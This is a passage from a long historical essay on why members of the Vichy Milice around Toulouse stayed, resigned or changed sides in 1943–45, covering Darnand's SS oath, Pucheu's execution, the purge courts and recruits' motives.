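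Many miliciens around Toulouse did leave. Berrardelli found 766 who resigned or otherwise quit between March 1943 and August 1944. At least 84 joined the Resistance, and then the French army, between June and August 1944. Several dozen hid with friends or distant relatives.

Almost 2,000 people in the region still belonged to the Milice on paper that August, but Berrardelli could trace only 533 in the convoy that left Toulouse with the retreating Germans, and 67 others who fled separately. These figures include wives, children and parents. Of the 533 in the convoy, 171 slipped away during the journey, 44 of them at Montpellier. Allied aircraft were attacking the road, so some people may have left only to escape the bombs. Still, almost a third of the people who had chosen to flee with the Milice changed their minds within weeks.

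Some of those who got away had committed serious crimes. Jean Darvoy, a 23-year-old Paris policeman on sick leave in Ariège, joined the Milice in July 1944 and became an inspector in its intelligence branch. He helped break up a maquis camp and arrest two resisters, one of whom died under interrogation. Darvoy left with the convoy, dropped out at Montpellier and joined the Resistance there. He then fought in the French army until the end of the war, and his superiors praised his service. The gendarmes didn't find him until October 1945, when he was training as an officer in a Moroccan regiment. A court sentenced him to seven years' hard labour.

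If Darvoy could do this, other men with similar records could at least have tried. Many probably overestimated how hard it would be. Pierre Méric, a young milicien from Lot-et-Garonne, later wrote that men like him had four choices: the Waffen-SS, the French army in North Africa, loyalty to Pétain or the maquis. He left out resigning and going home, which hundreds of miliciens in his region did.

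Burned bridges can explain why someone didn't surrender or join the Resistance, but not why he would volunteer for another operation instead of hiding. That choice needs another explanation, such as belief in the cause, loyalty to comrades or having nowhere to hide.

### Did Darnand try to change sides?

Darnand may have tried to join the other side in 1943, yet by 1944 he had more to answer for than almost anyone in the Milice.

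The evidence for this is thin. A 2018 blog biography of Darnand says that he tried and failed to join the Resistance, last approached the Free French in July 1943, and turned to Germany for good only after that. The blog isn't a strong source, and its figure of more than 35,000 Milice members in 1944 is above even the highest archival estimate.

Berrardelli also mentions indirect approaches to the Resistance, but places them in the summer of 1944, when several local Milice chiefs were doing the same. The claim comes from Michèle Cointet's 2013 history of the Milice. The cited page falls between those cited for Darnand's SS oath in August 1943 and for the fighting at Glières in early 1944. If Cointet's account is chronological, these approaches may have taken place in late 1943 instead.

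Darnand probably did make some approach to the Free French, though the two accounts of it may go back to the same testimony. The date matters a lot. If he approached them before his oath, he went to the Germans after finding that option closed. If he approached them afterwards, he didn't regard the oath as a final break.

An approach in July 1943 would also fit poorly with the usual story that the Milice's crimes left Darnand no way back. The Milice had no weapons that month and had killed few people. If the Free French turned him down then, he lost his way back before the Milice committed most of its crimes.

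### The oath to Hitler

Sources give different months for Darnand's oath. Berrardelli dates it to 18 August 1943. Audiat, in *Waffen SS et Milice*, puts his enlistment and oath in October. The wartime file released by the CIA records a Paris radio report of 8 October that Darnand and fourteen senior Milice officers had enlisted in the armed SS, and that he would make a statement at Vichy the next day. The simplest explanation is that he swore the oath in August and announced it in October. Word seems to have spread before the announcement, since Berrardelli connects resignations in September to the oath.

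Darnand wanted guns because resisters were killing his men and neither Vichy nor the German army would arm the Milice. He had earlier been unwilling to send miliciens into the SS if they might have to fight other Frenchmen. That summer he agreed to supply 400 Milice leaders for the new French SS unit, and the SS agreed to supply weapons. About 200 to 300 miliciens followed him into the SS in October, and the first guns arrived in November.

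The oath fits Schelling's idea of commitment quite well, except that Darnand's audience was his own ally. Some SOL members had thought the Germans banned their organisation from the northern zone because they distrusted Darnand. A man who had publicly sworn loyalty to Hitler would find it much harder to change sides, so he was safer to arm. This is a guess about how the SS saw it, but it fits the order of events.

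Darnand wanted more than guns. According to the CIA file, in September 1943 he, Déat and several others wrote a plan for a new French government led by collaborationists and addressed it to the German government, which refused to acknowledge it. He seems to have acted more from ambition than from feeling trapped.

### Pétain's letter and Darnand's reply

On 6 August 1944, two months after the Normandy landings, Pétain sent Laval a letter condemning the Milice's abuses. Darnand replied that Pétain had praised and encouraged him for four years. He said Pétain was telling him he would be a stain on the history of France only now that the Americans were at the gates of Paris, and might have thought of this earlier.

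Pétain was presumably trying to restore his own standing at Darnand's expense. He had known about the Milice's violence for months, so Darnand was right about the timing. The letter would also make it harder for Darnand to tell a court that he had only served France's legal head of state.

Darnand's reply shows that he knew how badly the war was going in France and expected to take the blame. He and his staff had been planning for a retreat since June. So when he stayed in August, it wasn't because he thought the Germans would hold the country. But the reply isn't clear evidence that he stayed because he had burned his bridges. He sounds angry that a man he had served was abandoning him, and he could have felt that way even if the Allies had offered him a pardon.

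Darnand did hide in the end. N.Z. Press Association's *Darnand Taken*, a June 1945 report, describes how three British sergeants arrested him at a house north of Bergamo in northern Italy. One of them had heard a mechanic whistling a French song under a car, and the mechanic turned out to be a former milicien. A French firing squad shot Darnand that October. His fame would have made hiding difficult at any point, but he went into hiding only when there was no German army left to fight for, and burned bridges can't explain why he waited so long.

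### Did leaders trap their own men?

Commanders have sometimes deliberately cut off their own troops' retreat. An article from the University of Virginia School of Law gives the examples of William the Conqueror and Hernán Cortés, who supposedly burned their ships after landing, and Julius Caesar, who reportedly made his soldiers leave their horses behind before a battle in Gaul. Some of these stories have been embellished (Cortés seems to have scuttled his ships, not burned them), but the tactic is real. A leader of collaborators could do something similar by making sure all his followers had committed crimes.

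Audiat says Darnand joined the SS to draw the Milice after him. If so, it didn't work very well around Toulouse. Berrardelli found only 31 miliciens from the region who joined the Waffen-SS before September 1944. Between September and December 1943, 210 left the Milice, and four of the nine departments lost their chiefs. The oath was only one of their reasons for leaving, but it didn't keep them in the Milice. It may have hurt those who stayed, because people later called miliciens "Darnand's Waffen-SS" whether or not they had joined it.

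Pierre Lacomme, the new Milice chief in Haute-Garonne, wanted to keep only the convinced and seems to have pushed waverers out. In September 1943 more than 200 people in the department, most of them miliciens, received letters, supposedly from communist resisters, that threatened them with death unless they resigned by 1 October. The police concluded, partly on the word of a Milice typist, that the Milice had written the letters itself. Berrardelli found 26 resignations that followed directly from the letters and thinks the real number was at least 150. The Milice then wrote to those who had resigned and called them cowards.

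Lacomme made his organisation more extreme by selection, meaning that its less committed members left, not that those who stayed changed. He did this while people could still leave fairly easily, which is almost the opposite of burning followers' bridges.

By 1944 the Milice needed men and was much less willing to let them go. Chiefs in the region rejected dozens of resignations in February and March, when they were short of volunteers for Glières and had started choosing men to send. In June they rejected 53 more, and the most fanatical chiefs treated anyone who left as a deserter. In Tarn-et-Garonne, Gabriel Dumontier locked up about ten miliciens who refused to carry weapons. But this was ordinary compulsion, and it sometimes backfired. André Pourque tried to resign in March to avoid fighting at Glières, and joined the Resistance when his chief refused.

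The closest thing to a deliberate trap was a plan, during the retreat, to send miliciens' families to Lyon first. Berrardelli says this was meant to encourage the men to go too. But when about 150 people, including wives and children, reached Bordeaux from Pau, the Milice there said it had no room for the families. Fewer than 50 people went on with the convoy. Much of that drop was families staying behind, but Berrardelli also reports that leaving them badly damaged the men's morale.

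There doesn't seem to be any direct evidence that Milice leaders ordered their men to kill so that the men could never go back. The leaders had simpler reasons for ordering killings, and most of the men who could no longer go back probably ended up in that position without anyone planning it.

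## Fear of punishment and the chances to change sides

Whether a collaborator could change sides depended partly on the people he would have to surrender to. By 1944 the Free French and the Resistance were threatening collaborators with very severe punishment, but did little to convince them that stopping would reduce it.

### What a threat has to do

Whether a threatened punishment makes people stop depends on the difference between what happens to those who stop and what happens to those who continue, which is the gap between *Dl* and *L* in the choice formula. The punishment's size, such as ten years in prison or death, and its certainty, meaning the chance that it will happen, aren't enough to predict whether people will stop.

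Suppose a milicien expects Germany to lose and thinks the French have a 60% chance of catching him if he carries on to the end. The sentence is ten years, so he expects to serve six on average if he carries on, but all ten if he surrenders. Doubling the sentence raises these figures to twelve and twenty years, which makes surrender look even worse by comparison. A promise of three years for anyone who surrenders would be much more likely to persuade him, even if the sentence for everyone else stayed at ten years, provided he believed it.

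This leaves out people who stop without surrendering. A man who resigns early and goes home may be less likely to be punished at all, and in that case a heavy threat does give him a reason to leave. So threats may be better at getting men to quit the Milice than at getting them to change sides.

### The warnings and the purge laws

The BBC promised every day that miliciens would be shot, without distinguishing a man who had resigned in January from one who was still torturing prisoners in July. Resisters also posted miniature coffins to collaborators, which could frighten a man into resigning but gave no indication of what would happen to him if he did.

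Over time, the law distinguished a little more between collaborators. In September 1943 the French Committee of National Liberation, the government that de Gaulle and General Henri Giraud had formed in Algiers, announced that it would try Pétain and his ministers for treason. An ordinance of 26 June 1944 provided for special courts to try collaborators throughout France. Another, of 26 August, created the offence of "national indignity", which covered membership of the Milice and carried the loss of civic rights. Judges could lift this penalty for someone who had later fought Germany or taken an active part in the Resistance.

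Some miliciens benefited from having changed sides. Berrardelli describes Abel Salles, the president of a flying club in the Gers, who had lost interest in the Milice without resigning. In June 1944 he gave the Resistance two aircraft he had hidden since 1940. A court sentenced him to national degradation for life in March 1945, but rehabilitated him two months later after several resisters spoke for him. Claude Bassier, a 19-year-old student, had reported three people to the Germans, but he left the Milice, joined his brother's maquis and worked for its intelligence service. His maquis commanders testified for him, and he got six years of national indignity and no prison.

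But nobody in the Milice could have known this in time. The convoy left Toulouse on 18 August 1944, eight days before the ordinance on national indignity. Collaborators who wondered how the other side would treat them had to judge by what had happened to people who had already tried to change sides, and the most famous case was discouraging.

### Pierre Pucheu's safe passage

Pierre Pucheu, a tailor's son, became a senior figure in the French steel industry and then served as Vichy's interior minister from the summer of 1941 to April 1942. In October 1941 resisters killed German officers in Nantes and Bordeaux, and the Germans shot almost a hundred hostages in reply. Many people believed Pucheu had helped choose the hostages. Manawatu Times' *Most Hated Man in France on Trial* (1944) reported the allegation that he had picked 60 of them.

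Pucheu decided fairly early that Germany would lose. His account comes from testimony quoted in *The Pucheu Case and "Free France"* (Sorel, 1944), a hostile article in a Trotskyist magazine. In October 1942, a month before the Allies landed in North Africa, he told Pétain that Vichy could no longer wait on events and should open talks with the American chargé d'affaires without Laval's knowledge. He then went to Lyon and offered his services to Giraud, who was planning his own return to the war. Giraud confirmed at Pucheu's trial that they had met and agreed that France could not remain Germany's accomplice.

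After the landings Pucheu went to Spain. Giraud, by then in command in North Africa, wrote that he would be welcome and promised him safe passage. Pucheu reached Casablanca in May 1943 expecting to serve as a reserve officer, but within days Giraud had him arrested. De Gaulle had not yet moved to Algiers, so Giraud himself broke the promise, though he was under growing pressure from de Gaulle's supporters and the Communists. It is unclear how much the promise of safe passage covered, and Giraud may have meant only that Pucheu could come and fight, not that he would be pardoned.

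The Committee moved Pucheu to a prison in Algiers that October. According to EHRI's *procès Pucheu*, a list of the surviving trial papers, a military tribunal heard the case between 4 and 11 March 1944. Pucheu denied that it had any right to judge him, and said he had helped Henri Frenay, a Resistance leader who now sat on the Committee, to get out of occupied France. TIME's *For Collaboration, Death* reports that even some Gaullists testified that his change of heart came before the landings. Giraud asked the judges to put off their decision until France was free. The prosecutor, General Pierre Weiss, argued that the enemy had profited from Pucheu's actions. The judges took an hour to sentence him to death.

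Sorel reports that Weiss dropped the charge over the hostages, and that the tribunal cleared Pucheu of making arbitrary arrests and of helping to overthrow the Republic. It found him guilty of dealing with Germany as a minister and of encouraging French servicemen to join the German side. The Spectator's *The Trial of M. Pucheu* (1944) pointed out that much of the vital evidence was in occupied France, out of the court's reach. Convicting him for dealing with Germany set a more frightening precedent than a murder conviction would have, because many more people had worked with Germany than had picked hostages.

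TIME's *La Comédie Est Finie!* describes how Pucheu's case ended. A higher court refused a new trial and de Gaulle refused clemency, though he seems to have regretted it. On 20 March Pucheu turned down a blindfold and gave the firing squad its orders himself.

### The effect on other collaborators

Vichy's propagandists made sure that people in France heard about Pucheu's trial. On 12 March, the day after the last hearing, Henriot recorded a radio editorial about it, *Staline en Afrique* (Henriot, 1944, listed on phonobase.org). The front-page article *Un procès édifiant* (Journal du Lot, 1944) reported that Pucheu had taken every precaution before "betraying" and had got a letter of welcome from Giraud, but was in prison six days after he arrived. It added that some betrayals go unrewarded. Four days later the newspaper reported the execution in a few lines and praised Pucheu's courage (Journal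 du Lot, 1944).

The best direct evidence of what collaborators thought of the execution comes from an opinion poll by the Service de Sondages et Statistiques, a small Resistance group that ran secret surveys in occupied France. Between 26 April and 15 May 1944, the group asked 432 people whether they approved of the execution, and 60% did. Its members had never run a poll before they joined the group and had to invent most of their methods, according to *Les sondages d'opinion clandestins dans la France occupée* (Grémy, 2009).

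*Le procès Pucheu* (1944), the group's report on the answers, shows that 91% of resisters approved but only 44% of civil servants did. The pollsters noted that civil servants were more or less directly threatened themselves. They also grouped the replies of people who called themselves neutral but had been mixed up in collaboration, and one typical answer in this group was that the execution would discourage others like Pucheu from changing sides.

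So at least some compromised people drew this conclusion within two months of his death. The report doesn't give their number, and they had an obvious interest in arguing for leniency. They were also talking about what other people would do, and none of them said that they themselves had been about to change sides and had now decided against it.

Pucheu's execution seems to have had a limited effect on what miliciens did. Berrardelli found only 29 miliciens around Toulouse who joined the Resistance before June 1944, so most of those who switched did so after the execution. He thinks the true total was more than 200. The Normandy landings probably did far more to make people switch than Pucheu's death did to stop them. In the Lot, where the local paper had carefully explained the lesson of his execution, only 12 miliciens reported for duty in June. Most of the rest had stayed at home, and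 Pucheu's fate gave them no reason not to.

Senior men had more reason to see Pucheu's case as a warning. An ordinary milicien could change sides by turning up at a maquis where somebody knew him, but a minister or national leader needed a promise from the other side's leaders, the kind that had failed Pucheu. Pucheu had been under arrest for about two months by July 1943, when Darnand may have approached the Free French. Darnand may have understood what the arrest meant for him before he swore his oath to Hitler, but there doesn't seem to be any record of his saying so.

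Besides Pucheu's case, collaborators also had the precedent of Couve de Murville, who had crossed to North Africa earlier in 1943 and kept his career. They could reasonably have concluded that the Free French would accept a finance official but not an interior minister. De Gaulle may even have wanted them to draw roughly that distinction.

### What happened to the miliciens who were caught

Resisters and crowds killed around 9,000 suspected collaborators across France, many before or during the fighting of the Liberation. Some of those killed had a rudimentary hearing first. At Le Grand-Bornand, a village in the Alps, resisters put 97 captured miliciens before an improvised court martial on 23 August 1944. It acquitted 21, and a firing squad shot the other 76 the next day.

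The deaths at Moux, a village in the Aude, make it harder to tell whether miliciens were better off stopping. The Milice had sent its families from Toulouse on a train carrying 250 to 300 people, mostly women, children and the elderly. The train got stuck at Moux on 20 August, and the Red Cross took in 150 to 200 of the women and children. Sixteen miliciens refused to leave their families and stayed behind. The liberators shot them at the end of the month, while the men who went on with the convoy lived longer.

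Public executions followed in some towns. In Grenoble on 2 September, a court martial set up under the new government's rules tried ten young miliciens and sentenced six to death. Evening Post's *Vichy Militia Executed* (1944) reported that 4,000 people, including women carrying babies, watched the shooting and cheered. According to Executed Today's *1944 six milice collaborators in France* (2012), a loudspeaker announcement before the shooting condemned the court for only imprisoning the other four. The local Liberation Committee objected to the judges' decision to treat some of the ten differently from others.

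A milicien's risk of summary execution varied a lot from place to place. Berrardelli cites a study that counted 145 such executions in six departments around Toulouse after 20 August. Ariège had 42 and the Tarn 15. Farther away, Côte-d'Or had 276 and Deux-Sèvres had none. Departments where collaborators had been more active and violent generally had more executions, but the correlation was loose. The Lot had 24, the same as the Hautes-Pyrénées, which had several times as many active miliciens.

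The courts distinguished better between degrees of guilt. Berrardelli found no death sentence from any court against a milicien from the Basses-Pyrénées, where the Milice had been relatively moderate. People whose only offence was joining the SOL or the Milice usually went before a civic chamber, which gave lighter penalties. Of the at least eleven miliciens executed after trials in the region's regular purge courts, five had worked for the second service.

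Nationally, the purge courts passed 6,763 death sentences, 3,910 of them on people tried in their absence. The state carried out fewer than 800, a little over a quarter of the sentences passed on defendants who were present. Parliament passed an amnesty for lesser offenders in January 1951 and a much broader one in August 1953. The number of people in prison for collaboration fell from about 40,000 in 1945 to 62 by 1956.

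### Staying in France or fleeing

Punishment became milder with time, so people benefited from avoiding early capture. The first courts around Toulouse, which sat mostly between September and November 1944, condemned 42 miliciens, apparently all to death. The regular purge courts that replaced them worked for six more years and handled far more people, but led to only about a quarter as many executions.

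The early courts tried those who had stayed in France or given themselves up. Those who had fled to Germany began to return in May 1945 and mostly faced the later courts, which sentenced many of them to hard labour or up to twenty years of national degradation. In terms of French justice, going to Germany with the Milice may well have been safer than stopping in August 1944.

The comparison is imperfect, partly because the early courts tried several local leaders, such as Colonel Airaud, who might have been shot whichever court tried them. Fleeing was also dangerous. About 200 miliciens from the region ended up in the Charlemagne brigade, which the Germans sent to fight the Red Army, and they would probably have been better off in a French prison.

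Disappearing altogether was the best way to avoid punishment. Pincemin, who had led the Milice in Ariège and Haute-Garonne, reached Argentina in 1947 and died in Buenos Aires in 2001. History Hit's *Collaborating With the Enemy* describes how Touvier, who had picked the seven Jewish prisoners at Rillieux, hid in France under a death sentence until it expired. The president pardoned him for the remaining penalties in 1971, and the police arrested him again only in 1989. Roger Boissard belonged to the Milice in Tarn-et-Garonne only until April 1943, before it had any weapons, but a court later sentenced him to death in his absence and he spent the rest of his life in Colombia. He may have been sentenced for something else he did, but if not, leaving sixteen months early gave him no legal benefit.

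A milicien in August 1944 couldn't have foreseen that the courts would become more lenient or that parliament would pass amnesties. He could see that men who stayed behind were being shot, which would have made going to Germany look sensible.

### Two units that did change sides

Soviet partisans and French resisters each persuaded armed units with terrible records to leave the Germans. These units differed from the Milice in important ways, but their defections show that men who had taken part in massacres would still accept terms.

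Vladimir Gil, who used the name Rodionov, was a Soviet lieutenant colonel whom the Germans captured in 1941. He agreed to lead Russian prisoners of war for the SS, and by the summer of 1943 he commanded a brigade fighting partisans in Belarus. In May and June of that year, the brigade took part in Operation Cottbus, in which German and auxiliary forces killed thousands of people, many of them unarmed villagers.

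The local partisans sent letters to the brigade and then negotiated with Gil. They offered the men their lives and a chance to redeem themselves by fighting, and agreed that the brigade could stay together under Gil's command. The offer excluded a few people. The partisans wanted Pavel Bogdanov, a captured Soviet general who ran the brigade's counter-intelligence, and Gil arrested him and handed him over. On 16 August 1943 the brigade killed the Germans attached to it and changed sides. Estimates of how many men went over range from about 1,200 to well over 2,000.

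The Soviets kept the main part of the bargain, at least at first. They renamed the unit the First Anti-Fascist Partisan Brigade, gave Gil the Order of the Red Star and sent his men to attack German garrisons. The brigade lost most of its men in a German offensive in the spring of 1944. Gil died of his wounds that May, so we can't tell how Stalin's government would have treated him after the war. Bogdanov was shot in 1950.

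A year later, in August 1944, the Germans moved an SS division made up largely of former auxiliary policemen from Belarus to eastern France to fight the Resistance. On 27 August two of its Ukrainian battalions, one near Vesoul and the other near Valdahon, killed their German officers and joined the local resisters. Together they had about 1,300 men, and they brought mortars and machine guns. One of the battalions was descended from the police battalion that had helped burn the Belarusian village of Khatyn in March 1943, killing 149 people.

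The French let them fight as complete units under their own officers, and in return, it seems, they helped clear the Germans out of the area. The Soviet Union then demanded them back, and many joined the French Foreign Legion, which protected them from being sent home.

Circumstances made it easier for both units to change sides. Germany was retreating, and partisans who could take the men in were nearby. Many of Gil's soldiers had volunteered to get out of prison camps where Soviet prisoners were starving to death in huge numbers, and the Ukrainians had no reason to die for the German occupation of Burgundy. Each unit also had a commander who could bring most of his men with him, so nobody had to desert alone.

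But the Milice at Tarbes, in the Hautes-Pyrénées, was in a somewhat similar position in August 1944. It was organised, its commander was willing to surrender, and a Resistance colonel, André Pommiès, considered taking the whole force into his own. Other resisters were outraged and made him hand the miliciens over. The circumstances were good enough for a deal there too, but Pommiès was not free to make one. Most of the Ukrainians' own division faced the same retreat and did not change sides. Defeat made these units willing to consider an offer, but I doubt they would have changed sides as units without terms.

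The French could be generous to the Ukrainians because their victims were in Belarus, and the resisters near Vesoul had probably never heard of Khatyn. In Tarbes, the people deciding whether to accept the Milice had friends whom it had beaten or killed. The Belarusian case is harder to explain, since Gil's men had been burning villages in the same region only weeks before. The partisans still took the deal, but they served a dictatorship that did not need the villagers' consent.

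### Why the Free French refused deals

The most obvious reason was justice. The families of the October 1941 hostages had a strong claim to see the former interior minister answer for what he had done, and it would have been hard to tell them that he was excused because he had realised early that Germany was losing. Pardons for changing sides also tend to favour well-informed and well-connected people, who can judge when to switch and know whom to write to.

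Pardons might also have encouraged people to join. The Milice was still recruiting in 1944, when Bassier joined in April and Darvoy in July. Joining for the pay or to avoid labour service would have looked less risky to a young man who knew he could switch sides when the Allies arrived and keep a clean record. Limiting the offer to people who had joined before a certain date would have reduced this problem, but the Free French would have had to convince everyone that they wouldn't later extend it to newer recruits.

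De Gaulle's committee also had to show that it was a government. In November 1942 the Americans had made a deal with Darlan and left him in charge of North Africa, which appalled the Resistance. In the spring of 1944 they still hadn't recognised the Committee, and Sorel notes that General Eisenhower had instructions to work with whatever local authorities in France he thought fit. Trying a Vichy minister showed that the Committee, not the Americans or Giraud, would decide what happened to such men. It also reassured resisters, who would otherwise have been more tempted to punish collaborators themselves. At the trial, Weiss said he wanted to avoid anything that might increase the danger of civil war.

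These are good reasons for refusing to let Pucheu go free, but weaker ones for inviting him, arresting him and then shooting him while thousands of other collaborators were deciding what to do. The Committee could have kept him in prison until the Liberation, as Giraud asked, and let a court in France weigh his crimes and his change of sides with the evidence in front of it. The secret poll suggests that the public would have accepted this. In it, 75% said the executions in North Africa should wait for the Liberation rather than continue, though the question mentioned Vichy's threats of reprisals against Gaullists and their families, which were probably what most of them had in mind.

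## Ideology and beliefs about how the war would end

A pardon would have tempted only people who wanted to stop fighting. A milicien who expected Germany to win saw no need for one, and neither did a man who thought it right to fight for Germany even if it lost. It would have taken different things to make these two men leave, because the first was wrong about the war and the second had unusual values, though people often call both fanatics.

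### Expecting victory and accepting defeat

In the choice formula, a man who expects a German victory has a high *q*, which bad news should lower. A man who values the cause for its own sake also values having stayed, whoever wins. Suppose this loyalty adds 50 to both outcomes in which the minor helper from the earlier example stays. Staying and losing is now worth 70 to him, while defecting before a German defeat is worth 60, so he should stay however bad the news gets.

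Many collaborators also believed that a German defeat would be a catastrophe for France. This belief alone doesn't change the formula. If a communist takeover would leave the minor helper worse off by 15, it would do so whether he had stayed or defected, so he should still defect once Germany's chances fall below 40%. The belief gives him a reason to stay only if he also thinks his own fighting might help prevent the catastrophe, or feels that he ought to fight regardless.

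The best evidence for telling ideology apart from an expectation of victory is what people did once victory had become very hard to believe in. Someone who was fighting only because he expected to win should have stopped. A man who hid money or got false papers probably expected to lose, whatever he said in public. Letters and diaries from the time are more useful than speeches, which leaders gave partly to keep their followers from leaving. Memoirs are even less useful than speeches, because the people writing them knew how the war had ended.

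Darnand's plans for a retreat don't settle whether he expected Germany to lose the war, because he could have expected it to lose France and still win.

### What the core believed

The Milice adopted the SOL's 21-point programme, which paired each thing to oppose with something to support. Members had to be against Bolshevism and for nationalism, and against "Jewish leprosy" and for French purity. They also had to oppose equality, Freemasonry and de Gaulle's supporters.

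The summary of Giolitto's history describes men who revered Pétain, hated the Republic and were obsessed with communism. They thought the maquis and the "Judeo-Saxons", a label that lumped Jews with the British and Americans, were helping Bolshevism, intentionally or not. They were certain that a German defeat would lead to a communist France in a Europe run from Moscow.

Many collaborationists also wanted a new Europe under German leadership, which helped them see themselves as patriots. *Volontaires français sous l'uniforme allemand* (Giolitto, 2007), a history of the 30,000 or so Frenchmen who enlisted in the German army, describes the volunteers as believing that they were serving France by fighting Bolshevism alongside the occupier. According to Audiat, the SS recruiting campaign of 1943–44 also appealed to Frenchmen who wanted to serve "Europe", while German propaganda warned that an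 Allied invasion would probably not free France and would make its troubles much worse.

On 19 December 1943, Darnand, Déat, Henriot and other leaders held a rally at the Vélodrome d'Hiver, the Paris cycling arena where French police had held thousands of Jews after the round-up of July 1942. They declared themselves ready for the crusade. Audiat remarks that the speakers then stayed in Paris, and that their followers were in no hurry to leave for the front before them. He was writing just after the war and despised these people, but his point is fair. A speech required very little of the speaker, so it's weak evidence of what he was willing to do.

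Fear of communism was also common well outside the core. In a radio speech on 22 June 1942, Laval said he wished for a German victory because without it Bolshevism would establish itself everywhere. Yet in August 1944 he was in Paris trying to recall the old parliament so that he could hand power to someone other than de Gaulle. De Gaulle distrusted the Communists too. A belief so widely shared can't by itself explain why a few thousand people left with the Germans.

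The prediction of a communist France was wrong but not absurd. Communists ran some of the largest Resistance groups, and two Communists joined de Gaulle's committee in Algiers in April 1944. In October 1945 the Communist Party won about 26% of the vote, more than any other party. But by then the party had accepted the disarming of its militias, and it left the government in 1947 without trying to seize power.

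### Hopes of rescue

By the autumn of 1944 the Germans had lost most of France, and anyone who still thought they would win had to believe that something was about to change.

German propaganda had been promising weapons of retaliation since 1943. The first V-1 flying bombs hit London on 13 June 1944, a week after the Normandy landings, and V-2 rockets followed in September. They killed thousands of people in London and Antwerp but hardly slowed the Allied armies. Because these weapons had turned out to be real, rumours of others were easier to believe. Such rumours are also hard to disprove, since nobody expects to see a secret weapon until it is ready.

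Many people on the German side also expected the Western Allies to fall out with the Soviet Union, and perhaps to join Germany against it. They were right that the alliance wouldn't last. In December 1944 British troops were already fighting communist-led resistance fighters in Athens. But the Allies had demanded unconditional surrender since January 1943, and none of them wanted Hitler as a partner. Believers could keep this hope through almost any military defeat, because it depended on politics in Washington and London. When President Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, with the Red Army about to attack Berlin, Goebbels took it as the turning point.

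The Ardennes offensive gave people more reason to think Germany might still win. On 16 December 1944 the Germans attacked through Belgium and Luxembourg, hoping to reach Antwerp and cut the British off from the Americans. Bad weather kept Allied aircraft on the ground for the first week, and the Germans advanced a long way. They attacked again in Alsace on New Year's Eve. The Americans planned to give up Strasbourg, and de Gaulle had to persuade Eisenhower to keep it. A French exile in Germany who thought in early January that he might soon be home was too optimistic, but the recent news gave him some reason for hope.

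That changed within a month. By late January the Allies had pushed the Germans back in the Ardennes, and the Red Army had reached the river Oder, about 70 kilometres from Berlin. From then on, simply expecting Germany to win can't explain much about why collaborators fought on. The few hundred Frenchmen who went into Berlin with the SS that April might still have hoped that the Allies would quarrel, but they can hardly have expected to win the battle.

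### Why people joined the Milice

Berrardelli found records of 1,560 people around Toulouse who joined the Milice between February 1943 and August 1944. The files include a reason for joining in 626 cases.

| Main reason for joining | Share of the 626 |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | 39% |
| Influence of family, friends or people in authority | 30% |
| Ideals | 23% |
| Mobilisation of other collaborationist parties | 3% |
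| Other | 5% |

The most common form of self-interest was avoiding forced labour in Germany, which motivated 194 of the 626 (31%). In May 1943 Laval sent a secret telegram exempting a quota of men born between 1920 and 1922 if they joined the full-time Franc-Garde. By late July, 964 men in the southern zone had been exempted. But the exemption was not very secure. Berrardelli traced 72 of the 180 men whom the Milice around Toulouse had put forward, and 14 of those 72 ended up working in Germany anyway. The regional chiefs used the labour service to get rid of men who refused to go to the Franc-Garde at Vichy or seemed lukewarm.

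Others needed money. Georges Dedieu, a factory worker in Ariège, earned 1,300 francs a month and couldn't support his family on it. The Franc-Garde offered him 2,500. René Mirande joined in Toulouse to avoid a third prison sentence and stayed for nine months because the meals were free.

Family ties mattered nearly as much. Berrardelli counted 653 members who came from 265 families, and one chief in Tarn-et-Garonne, Louis Pendaries, signed up six relatives, including his 14-year-old son. Some employers pressed their workers to join. A farm servant in the Gers who couldn't read signed a membership form without knowing what it was.

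Even among the 141 who joined for their ideals, 92 said they wanted to help France recover and 25 to restore order. These men may well have been sincere, but they weren't necessarily hoping for a National Socialist Europe.

Most of these reasons come from police interviews and trials after the Liberation, when a defendant would rather say he had been avoiding forced labour than admit he had admired Hitler. The real share of believers was therefore probably higher than 23%. But defendants can't have invented all the self-interested motives, since wartime documents record the exemptions and 229 of the recruits had no job.

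Two-thirds of SOL members whose reasons are known had joined for their ideals. The share of recruits who joined out of conviction fell sharply just as the organisation became more violent. If ideology drove the violence, it was probably the ideology of a few leaders and committed men rather than that of the typical recruit.

### Serving under Pétain at Verdun

*Heroes and Villains*, by Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, studies the influence of ideas without asking people why they joined. It uses an accident of the First World War to test whether admiration for Pétain made people more likely to collaborate a generation later.

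In 1916 the French army rotated its regiments through Verdun so that none stayed there too long. Pétain directly commanded the defence for only about the first two months, so whether a regiment served under him was largely a matter of timing. Cagé and colleagues found that 53% of the line regiments served under him. Because these regiments recruited locally, one can compare towns whose men had served under Pétain with otherwise similar towns whose men had not. The collaborators' names come from a list that French army intelligence compiled in 1945, the revised version of which covers 95,314 people.

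The towns had been similar before the war, but those linked to Pétain later produced 7% more collaborators per head. The increase was about the same for joining a fascist party, enlisting in German forces, hunting Jews and resisters, and collaborating economically. The towns linked to Pétain had also moved to the right in elections between the wars. Cagé and colleagues argue that the veterans, as heroes of Verdun, made Pétain's authoritarian views respectable and spread them to their neighbours.

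The design is much better than simply comparing right-wing and left-wing towns, because the army didn't choose the regiments for their politics. But the effect is small in absolute terms. The list names about 24 of every 10,000 people in France, so a 7% increase adds one or two names in a town of 10,000.

It also measures whether people ever collaborated, not whether they were still collaborating in 1944. Loyalty to Pétain may have made some people leave. After Pétain wrote a letter condemning the Milice, a man who had joined out of devotion to him had less reason to follow Darnand to Germany. Verdun veterans were at least in their mid-forties by 1943, and the men resigning were generally older. In Ariège, those who resigned were 40 on average, while new members averaged 24.

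### What the volunteers wrote afterwards

Ideology plays a much bigger role in the memoirs of Frenchmen who served in the LVF and the SS than it does in the court files. In *The French Who Fought for Hitler*, Carrard (2010) studied how these men explained why they enlisted and fought to the end. In a review of the book, the historian Dominick LaCapra says the men typically present themselves as unsung heroes with a genuine political commitment, and conveniently leave out what they knew about genocide.

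Carrard is right to treat the memoirs as partial answers to questions about motives. Only three of the volunteers' own writings in his bibliography came out during the war, and many appeared after 1990. By then the writers no longer had to persuade a judge, and belief in the cause was a more flattering motive than hunger or fear of the labour draft. Those who published memoirs had also survived and wanted to tell their story, so they were probably more committed than the average volunteer.

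Pierre Piquemal's case shows how hard it is to tell whether ideology motivated a collaborator. Piquemal, from the Basses-Pyrénées, went to Austria as a forced labourer in September 1943, worked on a farm and joined the Waffen-SS that December. In a memoir published in 2019, he says that serving Europe and defending Christian civilisation mattered more to him than the danger. That may be true, but he may also have joined to get away from farm work, and nobody can check that now.

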